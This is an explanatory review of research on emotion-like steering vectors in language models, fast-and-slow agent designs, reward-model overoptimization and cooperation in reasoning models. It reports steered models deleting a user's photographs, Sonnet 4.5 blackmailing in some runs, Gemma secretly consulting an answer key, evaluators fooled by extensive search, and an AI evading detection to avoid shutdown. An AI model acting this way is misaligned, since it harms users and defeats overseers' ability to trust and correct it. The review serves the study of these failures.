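### Retests and unsteered models

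*The Pain Axis* (2026) steered a model with a "pain" vector, which responds to harm aimed at the model itself. The model could press a button that permanently deletes the user's poems and photographs of their children, or use a switch that does nothing. It never chose the button without steering, but chose it 75% of the time when steered with the pain vector and 13% with a random direction of the same strength. The pain vector also made the model choose a button that turned on a desk lamp less often than usual, so a general preference for doing something over doing nothing does not explain the result. But the steered model named the harmful button whichever question the researchers asked, so they did not conclude that it preferred harm.

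Other researchers repeated the test in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) and only partly reproduced the result. Under the pain vector, the model deleted the user's files in 67% of trials when the harmful button was described first and in 9% when it was described second, so much of the effect was a shift towards the first option. When the alternative was a switch that did nothing, a sadness vector led to harmful choices about as often as the pain vector did. But when the alternative was a harmless action, the pain vector still made the model delete the photographs far more often than the sadness vector did.

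Signals that arise naturally seem to have weaker effects. Jhaveri and colleagues note that when conversations raised activity along the pain vector without steering, the model never chose the harmful option. But repeatedly rejecting the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, did make it express more frustration and break more rules. The rate at which it secretly looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points.

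Rejection is also evidence that a model's method isn't working, so the model might turn to the answer key for that reason alone, as Peiris's account would suggest. To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model in a way that lowered its frustration, then gave it the same history of rejection. The copy broke fewer rules, which is some evidence that frustration matters, though the extra training may have changed other things too.

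Emotional wording can also affect a model's moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding a positive emotion such as pride to a description of conduct usually made models rate the conduct as more acceptable, while adding a negative emotion such as fear usually made them rate it as less acceptable. On one set of cases, adding emotion reversed up to 20% of judgements. Human raters showed no such systematic shift, and more capable models were less susceptible.

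### Taking the signal out

If activity along the "nervous" vector is 3 before a risky command and 1 before a safe one, steering by a fixed amount, such as subtracting 2, lowers the values to 1 and −1 but keeps the difference between them. Removing the direction sets both values to 0, so they no longer indicate which option is worse.

The experiments on blackmail, cheating and destructive actions raised or lowered individual signals but left the rest of the model's evaluation working. They are more like giving someone an anti-anxiety drug than destroying their vmPFC.

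Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tried actual removal in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between many pairs of tasks and found the direction in its activity that best predicted how much it favoured each task. Because this "preference vector" came from the model's choices rather than from emotional stories, it is a better candidate for an estimate of value. When they added the vector to the description of one task and subtracted it from the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction had no effect.

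They then removed the preference vector completely, and the model made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more of its choices. Evidently, amplifying a signal can control a model's choice even if the model doesn't need that signal to make its ordinary choice. So the experiments with "desperate" don't show that desperation caused Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail in 22% of runs without steering.

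Gilg and colleagues think the model spreads its evaluation over many directions, so the others can make up for the loss of one. As evidence, they could still predict the model's preferences from its remaining activity, though the predictions no longer generalized to unfamiliar topics. The steering result may not apply to larger models. In a small trial with Qwen-3.5-122B, an equally accurate preference vector had almost no effect on choices.

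If one direction isn't enough, the obvious next step is to remove several together. In November 2026, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did this in two small Qwen models. They found vectors for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear, and removed the whole subspace that these vectors span:

new activity = old activity − β × (the part of the activity inside the emotion subspace)

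With β at 1, nothing remains in the subspace. The models then had to say whether each of 600 tweets was positive or negative.

Removing any part of a model's activity might do some damage, so the researchers also removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. But the emotion subspace contained much more of the models' activity than the random ones. To make the comparison fairer, they lowered β until both removals changed the activity by the same amount.

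| Accuracy on tweets | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Whole emotion subspace removed | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Random subspace removed | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Emotion subspace removed, matched to random | 84.0% | 85.9% |

Full removal lowered both models' scores by more than nine percentage points. In the matched comparison, removing emotion-related activity lowered scores by 2.4 points more than removing random activity in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the extra drops were about half a point and were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

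The matched comparison is fairer, but judging by average activity, it removed only about two-fifths of the activity in the smaller model's emotion subspace and one-fifth in the larger model's. Khan and colleagues add that the emotion subspace overlaps heavily with the direction that separates positive from negative text, so the damage may not be specific to emotion.

Even after the full removal, both models performed far better than chance (50%). A similar experiment on models that process images, in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), lowered accuracy at recognising emotions from 99% to 81% on one set of pictures. The models must have kept useful information about emotion outside the subspace. Removing emotion may also involve more than removing information. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues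 that emotions in animals reorganise processing across many systems at once, which is much more than labelling a situation and shaping a reply.

Judging whether a tweet is positive is also a factual task, not a choice guided by values. Researchers could create a closer parallel to the patients by removing both the emotion vectors and every direction that predicts a model's choices, then giving the model real decisions. They could check whether it still chose consistently, kept to its stated aims and stopped before doing damage, and compare it with a model that had lost an equal amount of unrelated activity.

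## Combining fast evaluation with slow reasoning in AI agents

An agent's designers can reduce the influence of a fast evaluation, or use it for one job and not another, instead of removing it or leaving it unchanged. A simple model illustrates when a flawed signal is still worth keeping, though the model doesn't describe any real agent.

Suppose an agent has to estimate how much better one option is than another. It has a fast signal and a slower, reasoned estimate, and it combines them:

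estimate = *w* × fast signal + (1 − *w*) × reasoned estimate

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. Let *A* be the fast signal's mean squared error, which is the average of its squared mistakes, and let *B* be the same for the reasoned estimate. If the reasoned estimate is right on average and the two sets of mistakes are independent, then:

error of the combination = *w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*B*

The error is smallest when *w* = *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*). Keeping the signal is better than removing it only if *w* is below twice that value. With *A* at 17 and *B* at 4, the results are:

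| Weight on the fast signal | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 (signal removed) | 4.00 |
| 0.19 (best weight) | 3.24 |
| 0.38 (twice the best weight) | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | 5.25 |

The fast signal's error is more than four times as large as the reasoned estimate's, but the agent still does best by giving the signal a small weight. If the agent gave the signal half the weight, removing it would help, but reducing its weight would help more. So when people choose better after losing an emotional response, as in the investment game, the response may have been useful but too strong.

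The assumption of independent mistakes is often wrong, because someone who reasons by looking for arguments that support a first impression will repeat its errors. Once the average product of the two errors is as large as *B*, the best weight is zero. The model also assumes that reasoning can estimate value without the fast signal, which Hume would deny.

### Proposing, vetoing and pausing

Most real systems give fast evaluation a particular job, such as proposing options, vetoing them, triggering longer reasoning or scoring outcomes, rather than averaging its score with one from slow reasoning.

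The fast part of SOFAI-LM mainly proposes solutions. SOFAI-LM belongs to a family of systems called SOFAI ("slow and fast AI") that researchers at IBM and several universities developed. A small language model suggests a solution without reasoning first. A program checks the solution and lists the mistakes, and the model tries again. If it hasn't succeeded after up to 15 attempts, a reasoning model takes over.

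In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested SOFAI-LM on faulty computer programs. It repaired 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model alone. It also did better at colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour, solving 42% of the largest problems compared with the reasoning model's 2%. The comparison favours SOFAI-LM because the reasoning model alone did not receive the checker's feedback.

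A bad proposal can mislead the slower part. Seeing the failed attempts helped the reasoning model repair programs but made it worse at colouring networks. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect the results differ because a bug needs only a local repair, while a bad colouring may need a fresh start. The system also depends on an exact checker, such as the tests a program must pass, and no such checker exists for a job offer or a promise.

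SOFAI-LM's checker can safely veto any proposal because it is never wrong about whether two linked points match. A learned alarm would make mistakes. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 actions, ten of which are harmful, and its alarm catches nine of those but flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the alarm has a veto, it blocks about 500 harmless actions to stop nine harmful ones. The human habit of abandoning a plan at the first large loss has a similar fault, since people kept doing it when it cost them money.

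The same alarm does much less damage if it only makes the agent stop and think, which is how the original SOFAI design uses fast signals. In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, by Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, the agent has to cross a grid without knowing where the goal is. It loses 4 points for each move and 50 for breaking a rule, and earns 10 for reaching the goal.

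The fast solver picks the move that has led to the best results before, which makes it fairly close to affect-like evaluation. The slow solver weighs the rules against the wish for a short route, over many steps. After each fast suggestion, a controller decides whether to accept it:

1. It sets its trust in the fast solver to the lower of two numbers, the solver's confidence and the share of its past moves that broke no rule.
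2. It accepts the move if the route is going about as well as usual and trust is higher than a number called risk aversion, which the designer sets according to how serious a mistake would be.
3. Otherwise, it checks how much time is left and calls the slow solver if the expected improvement is worth the time.

The controller also replays past routes using only the slow solver and adjusts how readily it calls that solver. The table shows two experiments in which the fast solver moved at random a quarter of the time.

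| | Fast solver alone | Slow solver alone | SOFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, average score | −453 | −208 | −122 |
| First experiment, time per route | 1.3 ms | 236 ms | 70 ms |
| Second experiment, average score | −424 | −40 | −104 |
| Second experiment, time per route | 1.7 ms | 63 ms | 27 ms |

In the first experiment, SOFAI scored better than either solver alone. The second experiment had one fewer type of forbidden move and ran on a newer computer, and the slow solver alone scored much better than it had in the first. The researchers here tested SOFAI with five versions of the fast solver, each with a different amount of randomness, and it beat the slow solver with only one. When the fast solver moved entirely at random, SOFAI scored −430 and was no faster than the slow solver.

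The controller called the slow solver for only 37% of moves even when the fast solver was guessing, which shows the main weakness of letting fast signals decide when to think. In the first experiment, setting risk aversion to its maximum raised the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and nearly halved the number of broken rules. But to use this setting, someone has to know in advance that the situation is risky.

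### When search finds the evaluator's mistakes

A fast evaluator can also score outcomes. In best-of-*n* search, a language model writes *n* answers, a learned evaluator scores them, and the system uses the highest-scoring one. Developers also train models to produce answers that such an evaluator scores highly.

When this goes too far, the true quality of the answers falls even though the score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named this effect "overoptimization."

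Suppose an agent's evaluator correctly scores 999 in 1,000 plans, whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other one in 1,000 is a disaster worth −50, but the evaluator scores it 100. The agent always picks the plan with the highest score.

| Plans considered | Chance of picking a disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 |
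| 1,000 | 63% | −27.9 |

A little searching helps because the evaluator is right about almost everything, but extensive searching is very harmful because it finds the rare plan that the evaluator gets wrong. In the weighting model, a designer who measures *A* on ordinary options will therefore underestimate the signal's error on the options that an extensive search finds, and give the signal too much weight.

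Real evaluators have many small errors as well as a few large ones, so the decline is usually more gradual. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that larger best-of-*n* searches can make results worse because the evaluator was trained on answers unlike the ones it scores. It adds that methods that search a tree of possible steps may have the same problem.

Training without a separate evaluator doesn't avoid it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's preferences between answers. The quality of the answers still followed a curve that rises and then falls:

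quality = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the set-up. For example, with α at 1 and β at 0.5, quality peaks when *d* is about 2.7 and returns to its starting level when *d* reaches 7.4. Correcting for one known flaw, a preference for long answers, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

A better evaluator does help. In the example above, if only one plan in 100,000 fooled the evaluator, the agent could consider 1,000 plans and still average 9.4. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that having a strong evaluator judge a few answers can be better than having a weak one judge many. Its evaluators were reasoning models, so the improvement came partly from making evaluation slower.

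### Do models that reason cooperate less?

Fast evaluation may also affect how an agent treats others. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with a four-player game. Each player has 100 points and can keep them or put them in a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of those 100 points, but the group as a whole gains 100.

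Li and Shirado gave the game 100 times to models that answer at once and to models from the same companies that reason first.

| Models | Contributed, answering at once | Contributed, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

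GPT-4o also contributed less when the researchers made it reason, and its contribution rate fell to 33% after 15 reasoning steps. When groups played ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and receiving a share of GPT-4o's contributions.

The drop was small for Claude, which is the cleanest comparison because the same model was tested with reasoning on and off. The reasoning may also have introduced a selfish aim. In an example from Li and Shirado, GPT-4o planned its own reasoning steps, and the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the game's instructions did not include that aim.

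Later experiments don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game in which players could also reward and punish each other. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 of its 20 tokens on average, while Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason first, contributed 18.7. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed more at its highest reasoning setting (12.6 tokens) than at its lowest (9.3).

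Newer models often do not cooperate, even when they answer immediately. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in several one-off games in *CoopEval*, but they had told the models to maximise their own points, so the models may have been following instructions. When the models could agree on binding payments to each other, they achieved 80% of the possible gains from cooperation.

Reasoning can also favour cooperation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), six of nine models never cooperated with a player described as completely unlike them, but always cooperated once the stated similarity reached a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%. This makes sense if a similar player is likely to reach the same decision. More reasoning effort brought the models closer to what the formal theory recommends.

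Selfish calculation can't explain every failure to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's revenue by sharing information, which had no downside for the sender. Groups of o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would have allowed, while groups of the weaker o3-mini managed 50%. When the researchers automated the answers to requests, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work but hadn't been passing on what others needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, reached 79% without automated answers.

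The quick cooperation of older models was also less sensible than it looked. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a game in which cooperating is always the best choice for both the player and the group. Three older models that answered at once cooperated only about 60% of the time, while three newer reasoning models always did. In a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, the newer models cooperated about as much overall as the older ones. They did so selectively, in 91% of rounds with generous opponents and 18% with exploitative ones.

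The older models also cooperated more when the opponent's face showed friendly emotions. Faces made no overall difference to the newer models, though they still had some influence when other clues conflicted. De Melo and colleagues interpret this as giving a weak clue less weight when better ones are available, as an agent should under the weighting model. But the two generations differ in much besides reasoning, so the improvement may come from other changes in training.

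### Building in vulnerability

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente, Damasio and colleagues (2023) argue that an AI needs affect of its own, and that it must be vulnerable to have any. In their view, work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and responding suitably, but people with psychopathic traits can often do both without caring what happens to anyone.

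Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes how this might work. Designers would give the agent internal variables that stand for its "integrity" or "health", and the agent would try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good actions would restore it. In Damasio's words, the agent should behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

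Some human evidence supports the same conclusion, since callous people are less sensitive to moral norms and people who give a kidney to a stranger seem unusually responsive to fear in others. But vulnerability alone only gives an agent a reason to protect itself. When researchers strengthened a language model's representation of harm to itself, it became more willing to delete a user's files. To make an agent care about others, designers would have to connect other people's harm to its internal variables, and its moral behavior would depend mostly on that connection.

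The proposal could also fail in the way other learned evaluators do. An agent that searches hard for ways to keep its variables in balance might find one that involves no good action, such as avoiding information about the people it has harmed. Crable objects to threatening an AI with shutdown because the AI might learn to evade detection. An agent built to guard its own integrity might also have a motive to evade detection.

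Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms bear on AI safety, gives fast evaluation a larger role. He uses "valence" to mean something closer to motivation than to pleasure. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes (2023) calls it "the very substance out of which all normativity is built". By normativity he means desires, preferences and values. The series' *Introduction* describes valence as one of the most important parts of the brain's system for planning and learning from reward. Byrnes adds that understanding valence would not explain everything about values, just as understanding atoms does not explain everything made of them.

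If Byrnes is right, the weighting model misplaces the boundary between fast evaluation and reasoning, because a person's reasoned estimate of an option also depends on valence. The estimate's mistakes therefore could not be independent of the fast signal's. Removing valence would also leave the person with no goals to reason towards, much as Hume thought.

In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a growing view that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions, as opposed to those reached by reasoning in words. He argues that valence represents how good or bad something is, and rejects the theory that it is a command such as "more of this!" If valence is a representation, designers could measure and correct its errors, which they could not do with a command because commands are neither accurate nor inaccurate.

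Even if agents need something like valence, they don't need the human version. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) gave an early SOFAI system a slow solver based on a model of how people choose. That model reproduces several human inconsistencies, including the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more appealing to people when a slightly worse version of it is added. Reproducing these inconsistencies is useful for imitating people, but in an agent that shops for someone, the attraction effect would let a seller influence the purchase by listing a product that nobody is meant to buy.

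*In praise of empathic AI* (2024) points out that people tend to avoid empathising with strangers and tire of empathising, while ChatGPT's expressions of empathy showed neither bias. A machine that copied human empathy closely might therefore treat the hundredth person worse than the first. But ChatGPT's replies are the kind of performance that Christov-Moore and colleagues distrust, since a model can express concern for a stranger without giving that person's interests any weight when it acts.
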